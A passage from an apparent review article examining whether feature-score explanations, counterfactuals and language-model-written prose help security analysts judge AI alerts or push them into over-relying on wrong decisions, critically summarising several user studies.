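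Five of the 25 recommendations came with explanations that belonged to a different recipe. One set of explanations for oatmeal raisin cookies came from a recipe for pulled pork. Average trust dropped each time and then recovered. Anyone can spot that mismatch, but few analysts would notice if a developer accidentally swapped `auth_fail_10m` and `auth_fail_10d` in a feature list. This is a practical reason to avoid raw feature names, even if they don't affect trust.

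### Letting a language model rewrite the scores

A vendor can use a language model to explain a chart of feature scores in prose. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to such explanations. They showed 128 online participants seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts, from tasks such as estimating credit risk and finding defective products. Each participant rated every chart once on its own and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

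With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and average trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model produced similar increases.

The ratings measure perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues did not ask participants what the charts meant, and in the comment-checking study by Nimmo and colleagues, perceived and actual understanding were practically unrelated. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the text gave people an accurate picture of the model or only made them feel they had one.

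Their results are relevant to whether satisfaction leads to trust. Almost all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) went together with the increase in perceived understanding, so people who feel they understand a model may trust it more, whether or not they actually understand it. But this is a link between two ratings by the same people, and the experiment did not vary perceived understanding separately from the rest of the text.

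Some of that other content could have raised trust on its own. The language model was instructed to end with how the explanation helps real users and to include accuracy improvements where available. Its text for the product-defect chart included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That may be a good reason to trust the system, but the chart doesn't show it. The same chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points.

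It is also unclear how closely people read. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, which could be due to chance, so they may have skimmed it or paid less attention to the chart. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention and honesty checks, although the results for those 75 were similar to those for the full group. 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, which seems high for a sample of this kind, and some may have been thinking of chatbots.

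Perceived understanding and trust rose more among participants who used such tools less often. They may have learned something from the texts, but it would be worrying if, as novices, they accepted the written reasons uncritically. Language models can write careful explanations. For example, the one for the product-defect chart pointed out that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly, not why the anomaly occurred. But the instructions also asked for an analogy and a practical implication, and both encourage the language model to go beyond the chart.

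### One login in three wordings

The login with a risk score of 0.70 shows what can go wrong. With raw feature names, the analyst's screen might read:

> `f(x) = 0.70; E[f(x)] = 0.10; geo_nov_30d = 1: +0.367; auth_fail_10m = 4: +0.317; dev_mdm = 1: −0.083`

All of this is correct, and a developer could check it. An accurate version in plain words takes more space:

> The model gave this login a risk score of 0.70, against an average of 0.10 for the comparison logins. The score rose because the user had not logged in from this country in the past 30 days (+0.37) and because there were four failed attempts in the ten minutes before (+0.32). The company-managed device lowered it slightly (−0.08). These numbers show how the model scored the login, but not whether it was an attack.

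Whoever writes this has to know what the labels stand for. "The user has never logged in from this country" would be just as plain, but the data only go back 30 days. A language model that sees nothing except the label might get this wrong, or it might produce something more exciting:

> An attacker who had stolen the user's password tried to get in from a new country, failed four times and then succeeded. The attacker used a company-managed device to avoid suspicion and probably wanted to steal customer data.

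The feature scores support only some of the claims in these texts:

| Claim | Where it appears | Do the feature scores support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new country and the failed attempts raised the risk score above the average | Raw names, plain words | Yes |
| The managed device lowered the risk score | Raw names, plain words | Yes |
| Four login attempts failed | All three | No, but the login records do |
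| The person who failed four times also made the successful login | Story | No |
| Someone stole the password | Story | No |
| The attacker used a managed device to avoid suspicion | Story | No; the device lowered the score |
| The aim was to steal customer data | Story | No; none of the model's inputs concerns this |

The story contains no wrong numbers and is the easiest of the three to read. But it presents the one feature that lowered the score as a sign of cunning, so the analyst no longer sees anything in the user's favour. The language model could write the same story about the employee who forgot a password at a conference.

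## Do feature scores improve decisions, or lead staff to accept wrong ones?

Staff can accept many more wrong decisions without becoming any less accurate overall. Suppose that a system decides 100 alerts and is right about 80 of them. Analysts review its decisions without explanations, and then review a comparable set with a list of feature scores under each decision. These invented results show what could happen:

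| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions that analysts accept (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions that analysts accept (of 20) | 9 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 83 | 83 |
| Over-reliance | 45% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |

Without explanations, the analysts accept 72 right decisions and reject 11 wrong ones, so they reach the correct decision 83 times. With explanations, they accept 78 right decisions and reject 5 wrong ones, which also makes 83. Over-reliance is the share of the 20 wrong decisions that they accept, and under-reliance is the share of the 80 right decisions that they reject. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see no difference, although analysts with explanations accept three-quarters of the system's mistakes.

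Whether such a change helps or hurts depends on how good the system is. If $p$ is the share of its decisions that are right, $u$ is under-reliance and $o$ is over-reliance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

Putting the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance into the formula for a worse and a better system gives:

| System is right about | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
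|---|---|---|
| 50% of alerts | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| 80% of alerts | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 95% of alerts | 88.3% | 93.9% |

An experiment can therefore find that explanations help, harm or do nothing, just because the researchers chose a more or less accurate model.

The same accuracy can also lead to different amounts of damage. If the 20 wrong decisions were all attacks that the system had dismissed, six more attacks would get past the analysts. The analysts would also overrule six fewer right decisions, but some of those mistakes might have led to only a few minutes of needless investigation.

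Researchers count over-reliance in different ways, so rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Khadar and colleagues counted only switches from a right answer to the model's wrong one. The example of 100 alerts also includes cases where the analyst would have made the same mistake without the system.

### Confidence without accuracy in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. The cases came from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud-detection system, two sets of credit records, US income data and health measurements from pregnant women. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. About half rated their machine-learning knowledge as high, and two-thirds already knew about Shapley values, so the group probably understood the method better than most SOC analysts would.

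Every participant reviewed some cases with explanations and some without, as a control. They saw the model's score for every case, and in the cases with explanations they also saw the four features with the largest feature scores. They could look up the raw data, and they rated their confidence in each decision as weak, moderate or strong.

The explanations used eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in the features they treat as unknown. The odds ratios below compare each variant with no explanation, after adjusting for differences between cases and between participants. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The p-values in the last column are calculated from the published odds ratios and standard errors.

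| Variant | Fills in unknown features with | Odds ratio for accuracy | Odds ratio for higher confidence | p-value for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Mean baseline | Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 0.002 |
| Uniform | Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from another case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.41 |
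| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Conditional | Values from cases that resemble this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 0.0003 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with another outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 0.0007 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the conditional variant, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without explanations, this interval would be compatible with accuracy between 67% and 81% with explanations.

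The effects on confidence are clearer. With the conditional variant, the odds that a reviewer reported higher confidence were 58% higher than without an explanation. If 40% of ratings would otherwise have been "strong", about 51% would be with this variant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues name the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants as the ones that raised confidence. The effect of the filtered conditional variant is also significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at a stricter one that accounts for eight comparisons. In their abstract, they go further and describe the increase in confidence as consistent. All eight estimated odds ratios are above 1, but for half of the variants the increase could be due to chance.

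Explanations didn't save time either. Typical reviews took between 0% and 16% longer with them, depending on the variant. Participants got faster with practice, but not more accurate.

The conditional variant of SHAP raised reviewers' confidence the most. People found joint-marginal explanations clearest, but the effect of those explanations on confidence was uncertain. Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, so reviewers may have drawn the most confidence from the explanations that were least informative about how the model works.

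Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had an interest in the topic. But the finding that explanations didn't improve decisions does little to promote the company. They also released the review records, so other researchers can check the analysis.

### What higher confidence can't show

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret reviewers' higher confidence and unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of *automation bias*. Explanations that gave reviewers useful evidence should have raised their accuracy too, so the extra confidence may have come from a list that merely looked convincing.

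This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that reviewers accepted more wrong advice. They rated confidence in their own decisions, including decisions to disagree with the model. A reviewer who rejects a high score because it rests on an absurd feature may also feel more confident. In the example of 100 alerts, over-reliance rose sharply while accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy could equally have stayed the same if over-reliance had fallen or not changed.

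One result suggests that reviewers followed the model when it was wrong. Their accuracy dropped steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). But cases the model gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the paper doesn't report whether explanations made the drop steeper. Reviewers were also less confident on these cases, and much less confident when the model's prediction was uncertain, so they had some sense of the difficulty.

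The experiment's logs contain the model's predictions and the reviewers' decisions. Someone could probably use them to work out how often reviewers agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong, with and without explanations. This would require choosing a threshold for the risk score first, because reviewers saw that score rather than a decision to accept or reject.

Explanations may not raise confidence in every group. In the blocked-domain experiment by Roch and colleagues, people with security knowledge reported lower trust in the system when they had explanations. But trust in a system is different from confidence in one's own decision, and explanations could lower an analyst's trust while raising their confidence.

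### SHAP for processing alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested a task that resembles Tier 1 work, although the alerts concerned people's incomes and school grades. Participants saw only cases that a model had flagged, and had to separate the true alarms from the false ones. The 159 participants were mostly students who knew some machine learning.

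In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000. They judged each person twice, first with only the person's details and the model's confidence score, then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. An equivalence test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than the imprecise estimates from the fraud-review experiment. However, participants had already given an answer before they saw the SHAP values, so some may simply have kept it.

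The second experiment removed that problem by showing participants each case only once, either with or without SHAP. Its 57 participants judged whether a model had correctly predicted the mathematics results of pupils at two Portuguese schools. Accuracy again didn't differ significantly, but the confidence interval was so wide that explanations could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

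SHAP changed what participants thought about. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without an explanation mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that absences had a relatively large feature score. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in 5 of 14 cases. Drawing attention to a feature can help people who would otherwise have overlooked something important, but it can also lead them to give the feature weight just because the model did.

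The written comments from the first experiment show how this can go wrong. When a SHAP explanation seemed intuitive, participants took it as evidence that the prediction was right. When it seemed counterintuitive, they mentally adjusted the model's confidence score. One group decided that a score was too low because SHAP showed a capital gain reducing it, which seemed odd for a high earner. This may have been a sensible correction, or the model may have picked up a real pattern that the students didn't know about. The comments don't show which, because the groups wrote them afterwards and may have made their reasoning sound neater than it was.

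The model's confidence score influenced these students more than the SHAP explanations did. They mentioned it more than any other evidence except the person's details. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying, because such scores often don't match how frequently the model is right. The same could happen with a security tool that shows a risk score above a list of features. Analysts might accept a wrong decision because of the score and use the list only to justify it.

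### The average across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Participants worked without help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Haag reported differences in accuracy as *standardised mean differences*, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual results.

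| Comparison | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, compared with no help | 0.52 |
| Prediction with explanation, compared with prediction alone | 0.09 |
| The same, for explanations based on feature scores | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If individual accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, adding explanations to predictions would raise average accuracy by about one point. In the more carefully run studies, the increase would be about half a point and could be zero. Most of the large gain over working without AI seems to come from the prediction itself. A vendor who compares staff using a model with explanations to staff using no model could easily credit the explanations with that gain.

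Haag's small average benefit is consistent with the results of the two SHAP experiments, one by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues and the other by Weerts and colleagues. Neither could have been included in the average, because both had the same people work with and without explanations. Haag excluded such studies because participants might carry over what they learned from one condition to the other. Since different kinds of experiments gave similar results, the design alone is less likely to explain why the benefit was so small.

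But the meta-analysis covered only accuracy, and explanations could still affect decisions even though the average effect was near zero. In some studies, a rise in over-reliance could have cancelled out a fall in under-reliance. Haag also found moderate variation between studies, mostly due to a few unusual results. A particular explanation could still help or harm with a particular task.

### Giving up a right answer

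*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice. The 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final judgement. About half also saw SHAP values for the car's features.

The original model was right 98% of the time. The researchers altered some of its inputs to cause errors, so the advice participants saw was right only half the time. Because each question had two possible answers, this advice was no better than chance. Participants received no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's.

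On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The AI therefore made their decisions slightly worse overall, which isn't surprising given how poor its advice was. The more relevant comparison is between the two groups. The published correlations imply these averages:

| | With SHAP | Without SHAP |
|---|---|---|
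| Switches from right to wrong | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 0.64 | 0.56 |

People who saw explanations switched from right judgements to wrong ones more often, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The experiment doesn't clearly show that the explanations caused it.

Matschak and colleagues base their main conclusion on a questionnaire participants answered after the task. People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and those two beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. With both beliefs held constant, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches. The direct effect of transparency was −0.26 and the effect through the two beliefs was +0.43, for a net effect of +0.17, toward more harmful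 switches.

That explanation of over-reliance is plausible, but the experiment randomised only whether people saw SHAP values. Trust, responsibility and perceived transparency were opinions that people reported afterwards. Someone who had followed the AI all along might call it competent because that would make sense of their own behaviour. Explanations also increased perceived transparency by only 0.19 on the scale of the analysis. Multiplying this by the net effect of transparency gives about 0.03, so even if every link is causal, showing explanations had only a tiny effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency.

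Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet transparency had almost the same net effect on harmful switches (0.173) as on helpful ones (0.174). People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. With advice that was right 95% of the time, the same tendency could have improved their results.

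### Misleading alerts in a simulated SOC

Tasks involving car prices and school grades leave out much of what analysts deal with. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* describes an experiment in which participants handled clear, borderline and deliberately misleading alerts in a simulated SOC. For each alert, an AI tool recommended a priority and a severity, gave a brief explanation and indicated how certain it was. Participants worked alone and sometimes had to explain their decisions.

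Some participants accepted more and more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on. They also decided faster and described their later decisions as "obvious" or "straightforward". Others became sceptical after early mistakes and kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right. Participants were more likely to accept an assertive recommendation than a hedged one, and some mentioned the tone when they justified accepting it. A long run of confident recommendations also seemed to make participants move faster towards accepting them automatically.

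We would expect these patterns if presentation can lead analysts to accept wrong decisions. But the paper doesn't report the number of participants, acceptance rates or statistical tests, and some participants weren't SOC analysts. It also doesn't separate how often people accepted misleading recommendations from how often they accepted correct ones. Someone who decides faster and agrees more often may be over-relying on the tool, or may have learned to recognise its good recommendations.

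The paper links some participants' scepticism to early exposure to misleading recommendations, but it also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. The sceptics may have noticed early mistakes that the trusting participants missed, which would mean the two groups differed in skill or attitude rather than in their experience with the tool. Everyone also saw explanations, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

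### Explanations that nobody opens

Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added SHAP explanations to the tools of a working security team and logged what happened. The team's 11 analysts took turns handling incidents at a large company. A model classified files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the explanations showed the ten features that had influenced it most, with red bars for malicious and green for benign.

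The researchers collected data for 36 days before adding the tool and 43 days afterwards. The model triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further work. The analysis concentrates on those 17:

| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened an explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events in which the analyst agreed with the model | 9 | 6 |
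| Events in which the analyst disagreed | 0 | 1 |
| Events in which the model was uncertain | 0 | 1 |

The team already had an older explanation tool in the first period, and analysts opened explanations in about a quarter of events with either tool. According to the paper's abstract, the new tool didn't improve the accuracy of their decisions, but these figures measure only whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether the analysts or the model were right. Four events with an opened explanation are also far too few to measure any effect.

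The analysts had practical reasons to ignore the explanations. They made most of their decisions in an incident-tracking system, while the SHAP charts were in a collapsed menu in a different program. Some had missed the training session. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also came to doubt their assumption that understanding the model would help with triage. The model was one of several detectors that often gave conflicting results, and inspecting the suspicious file could be quicker than finding out why one detector had flagged it.

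The analysts agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 events in which it gave a definite answer, usually without opening an explanation. So if some of those answers were wrong, the feature scores played no part in most of the mistakes. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had seen something similar in an earlier study of people outside cybersecurity, who often agreed with a model whatever the explanation showed. In both studies, people seem to have decided to trust the model before considering the explanation.

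Three people who maintained the team's models were more interested in the tool, since their work includes finding out why a model made a mistake. They wanted it to show how certain the model was, too. One concern was that the top ten features account for only a small part of a prediction, so judging a decision by them could be misleading. SOC staff who do open an explanation may be misled in this way without realising it.

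### From a misreading to a wrong action

Take the employee who forgot a new password while at a conference abroad. The system locks the account, and an analyst has to confirm or reverse the decision. The analyst sees "new country +0.37", reads it as strong evidence of a stolen password, and feels confident enough not to phone the employee. The account stays locked and the employee misses a deadline. Several things had to happen for the misread number to do this damage:

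| Link | Closest evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst looks at the explanation | Logs from one SOC team | Observed, but only in a few events |
| The analyst draws a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support | Experiments with the public and with data scientists | Tested, but not directly on SOC staff |
| The conclusion makes the analyst more confident | Higher confidence in fraud review | Tested for explanations, but not for misreadings |
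| The confident analyst skips a check | Faster decisions in the simulated SOC | Mostly assumed |
| The check would have revealed the mistake | Procedures such as asking the user | Assumed, and different for each case |
| The wrong decision causes harm | None of these experiments | Depends on the organisation |

Researchers have mostly tested the early steps between seeing an explanation and making a decision, usually one at a time and on different people. Xuan and colleagues showed that members of the public read too much into a bar chart, but their participants had no decision to make. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed that some explanations raise confidence, but they didn't test what reviewers thought the numbers meant. These results therefore don't show whether misreading feature scores affects confidence or decisions. A reviewer could become more confident after reading every score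 correctly, and someone who misreads the scores could ignore them.

Whether confidence leads staff to skip checks is particularly uncertain. Skipping checks should shorten reviews, but in the fraud-review experiment, reviews took as long as before or slightly longer when explanations were added. Reading the explanations also takes time, though, which could offset the time saved by skipping checks. Participants could look up the raw data for each case, so a record of how often they did so would be more informative than the total review time.

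A high rate of misreading could therefore lead to few wrong actions, or a low rate to many. Suppose, with invented numbers, a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions and analysts open the explanation for 250 of them. They misread half of those, or 125, and skip a check because of it in 25 cases. If the check would have exposed the mistake in 15 of those cases, misreading leads to 15 wrong actions. If analysts had skipped the check in all 125 cases, and it would have exposed the same share of mistakes, misreading would lead to 75. The experiments give no good estimate of how often misreading leads analysts to skip a check, or how often that check would have exposed the mistake.

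Analysts can also accept a wrong decision when they read the explanation correctly, since the conference visitor and a thief with a stolen laptop can produce identical lists of feature scores. A misreading can instead lead analysts to rely on the AI too little, for example if they take "managed device −0.08" as proof that the user is genuine.

### Time pressure

Time pressure could make a misreading more dangerous, because an analyst with a long queue has more reason to stop investigating once a list of features looks plausible. Rastogi and colleagues report in their *Survey Perspective* that overload causes SOC teams to miss critical threats, and that AI tools from different vendors can produce conflicting or redundant alerts, which take further time to sort out.

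But pressure could also stop analysts from reading explanations at all, as may have happened in the team that Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed. Only one of its 11 analysts found time to complete the researchers' survey. The fraud-review, car-price and simulated SOC studies didn't compare people who had plenty of time with people who had little, so they can't show which of the two effects is stronger.

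Whether feature scores improve decisions may depend on where the explanation appears. Analysts in a hurry will probably skip an explanation if they have to open another program to see it. If a one-line reason sits next to the button that closes the alert, they may read only that.

### Shared responsibility

People may check less carefully if they think someone or something else is responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to justify their decisions processed information more carefully. They argue that a convincing explanation can make an AI look like a colleague who has already thought the case through, so people feel less need to think it through themselves.

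In the car-pricing experiment, harmful switches correlated more strongly with holding the AI responsible (0.32) than with trusting its competence (0.26) or perceiving it as transparent (0.14). But the correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The data therefore support a link between holding the AI responsible and following bad advice better than they support the idea that explanations cause people to hold it responsible. Participants also had little at stake, since nobody suffered if they got the price of a car wrong.

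In a SOC, analysts share responsibility with each other and with the system. A Tier 1 analyst who is unsure about the locked account might confirm the decision because Tier 2 can still reverse it. The Tier 2 analyst then sees a risk score of 0.70, a sensible list of features and a colleague's confirmation, and may assume that the colleague has already phoned the employee. All three reasons to keep the account locked would depend on the same risk score, even though they look separate, because the list only divides up that score and the colleague relied on both the score and the list. Neither the car-price experiment nor the simulated SOC can show how often this happens, because participants in both worked alone.

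## Which changes to explanations and training reduce misreading?

Members of the public recognise more unsupported conclusions when they see an on-screen note about what an explanation can't show. The evidence is weaker or more mixed for other remedies, such as fitting explanations to job roles, changing their format, or asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Most experiments on these remedies measured speed, trust or accuracy, so they don't show directly whether people misread explanations less often.

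### Different detail for each tier

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a framework that adjusts an explanation to the analyst's tier, the urgency of the alert and the stage of the investigation. They illustrate it with a phishing email that reaches a finance department:

| Tier | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | A threat score of 91 out of 100, a note that the sender's domain is known to be malicious, and an instruction to isolate the device |
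| 2 | A timeline from the email's arrival to the macro that ran three minutes later, the importance of the device, and the reasons for the detection |
| 3 | Feature scores, the type of model and its training data, and the matching entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods |

Tier 1 analysts can't misread feature scores they never see. CORTEX also replaces some scores with facts analysts can look up. Instead of a high score for "failed login", the analyst would learn that the same address had tried several machines, that "admin" is not a valid user on this one, and that the attempts match a known attack campaign. This targets the mistake of treating a feature score as evidence of an attack, because these facts, unlike the score, bear on whether the attack is real.

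Ndichu and colleagues also see a need for this kind of translation, listing explanation formats that don't match security concepts among the main barriers to explainable AI in SOCs. They cite a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model extra details about a network event before the model explains it. Analysts judged these explanations more accurate and more useful than the baseline.

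But the added context can be wrong. In another example, Rastogi and colleagues turn three log entries into a story that starts with "initial brute-force access" and ends with possible data theft. The log contains a single failed password for "admin", which is not a brute-force attack, and no successful login from outside. They also match the story to a technique for the Windows command shell, although the entries come from a Unix-like system. An analyst could notice these errors only by checking the log.

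Rastogi and colleagues report a pilot in which analysts sorted 10 alerts using either basic explanations or CORTEX. With CORTEX, average time per alert was 3.3 minutes, compared with 4.1 with basic explanations, and reported workload was 18% lower. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% with basic explanations.

The paper gives no sample size or statistical test for the pilot, so the differences could be due to chance. It also doesn't report how many alerts the analysts judged correctly. The trust figure doesn't measure their accuracy, because a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 100 alerts but right about only 70. An analyst who trusts it fully every time matches its confidence perfectly but accepts 30 wrong decisions, while one who spots all 30 mistakes matches its confidence only 70% of the time.

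### What Tier 1 doesn't see

A Tier 1 analyst who sees only a verdict and an instruction may be less likely to notice a mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged an AI's route through a maze. Some saw an explanation that stopped when the route crossed a wall, while others saw the crossing highlighted. People relied less on the wrong answer when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. Only 31 people saw these two versions, but the result suggests that hiding the part of an explanation that exposes an error can make people rely more on wrong answers.

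Feature scores seldom expose an error that plainly, since a thief and an honest employee can have the same scores. The scores also didn't significantly improve the decisions of the students whom Weerts and colleagues tested, so hiding them from Tier 1 probably does little harm. It could be more harmful to hide the timeline or any evidence in the user's favour. For example, "New country and failed attempts: lock the account" leaves out the managed device, which an analyst might want to check before locking anyone out.

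The risk is greatest when Tier 1 dismisses an alert, because Tier 2 then never opens the more detailed view. Two of CORTEX's rules could add to the problem. Urgent alerts come with the shortest explanations, although mistakes about them may do the most harm. The system also learns which panels an analyst skips and can leave them out of later alerts, so an analyst who habitually skips the evidence against an alert might gradually stop seeing that evidence.

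A SOC could keep the short summary and still avoid most of this. It could let analysts at every tier open the full explanation, whereas CORTEX reserves Shapley plots for particular roles. It could also always include the strongest fact against the alert in the summary, which would add one line for a Tier 1 analyst to read.

### Prose, confidence bars and counterfactuals

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI assistant's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each sorted 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives.

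The confidence display used bars and colours. The prose version gave two or three sentences that led from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactual version showed what would have changed the recommendation, for example if the source address had not been on a list of known threats, and sometimes had sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar with prose underneath that participants could open.

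| | Confidence display | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Participants changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Each accuracy percentage comes from 96 decisions, so the gap between the hybrid and the counterfactuals is about four decisions and is not statistically significant. Counterfactuals had the highest workload and took the longest, but analysts liked them for testing whether the AI's logic matched their own.

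Participants read prose explanations fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends prose as the first explanation for junior staff, followed by a counterfactual. That would give a persuasive format to the people who seem least likely to question it. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, so readers can't work out how often novices over-relied on the prose.

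Rajhans overstates what two of the other measures show. The trust ratings, which the paper calls "trust calibration", measure how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust. The paper also describes the hybrid's 23% as justified reversals, although its own definition includes every changed decision, even a change from right to wrong.

The main statistical result is surprisingly strong for so few alerts. With four alerts per format, one participant's accuracy could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so chance should make the scores vary widely. The F statistic compares the differences between formats with this random variation. If all the answers were independent, the published averages would give an F of about 3, but Rajhans reports 18.42. That could happen if nearly everyone got the same alerts right, but then the results could depend on which alerts came with which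 format. Rajhans rotated the order of the formats but doesn't say whether the alerts were rotated too.

Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether analysts do better with any of the formats than without AI. None of the formats used feature scores. The results justify testing a hybrid format in a SOC, but not yet replacing feature lists with one.

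### Feature scores against counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is meant to prevent the mistake of subtracting a feature score to estimate what the risk score would have been without that feature. For the login, a single counterfactual might be "with one failed attempt instead of four, the score would have been 0.35". An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as "with up to two failed attempts, the score would have stayed below 0.50". (The numbers are invented.) Both come from running the model on changed inputs, so the analyst doesn't need to subtract anything.

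Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. An analyst who reads about the failed login attempts could ask the user whether they were responsible. But a counterfactual describes only the model. A thief who guessed the password on the second try would get a lower score but be just as dangerous. Xuan and colleagues also found that people can read too much into counterfactuals.

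In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices with an AI's help. They randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, feature scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations.

Röber and colleagues estimated that intervals reduced error by 0.164 on the scale of their analysis, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and feature scores by 0.097, but the three formats didn't differ significantly from one another. These results don't establish the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior. Intervals may well be better, but the experiment could also have produced this pattern if all three formats helped by a similar, small amount.

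Participants then had to predict both the true price of other houses and the AI's estimate, without seeing the AI's estimate or an explanation. The groups performed about equally well, so there is no sign that any format gave people a better understanding of the model. In the last part, they chose between the AI's estimate and their own. People in the interval group chose the AI more often than those without explanations, as long as they could see all the information about the house. The AI usually made smaller errors than the participants, so relying on it was often sensible. Röber and colleagues didn't measure whether intervals also made people choose the AI when it was wrong.

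Counterfactuals can also confuse people. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied HR managers using a recruiting system. Counterfactuals either had no effect on the managers' objective understanding or reduced it, particularly among those with low or moderate AI knowledge. Managers who rated their own AI knowledge highly were overconfident. HR managers are more like non-technical security managers than like SOC analysts.

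### Letting people explore

Sliders that let people try different values should, in theory, help them test their assumptions about a model. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, examined how much control helps. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour to work out how six features were related. The features were labelled A to F, so the students couldn't rely on outside knowledge. They could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. The settings that determined which features were likely to change stayed fixed for one group and varied at random for a second, while a third group controlled them with sliders.

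| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Objective understanding | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with their own controls explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the model any better and found the task more demanding and frustrating. The problem was fairly easy. Every group averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left limited room for improvement. A real detector has many more inputs, and an analyst who knows what they mean might use sliders more purposefully. But an analyst with a few minutes per alert can't spend half an hour exploring, so a vendor would do better to show one or two well-chosen counterfactuals.

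### Deciding before seeing the advice

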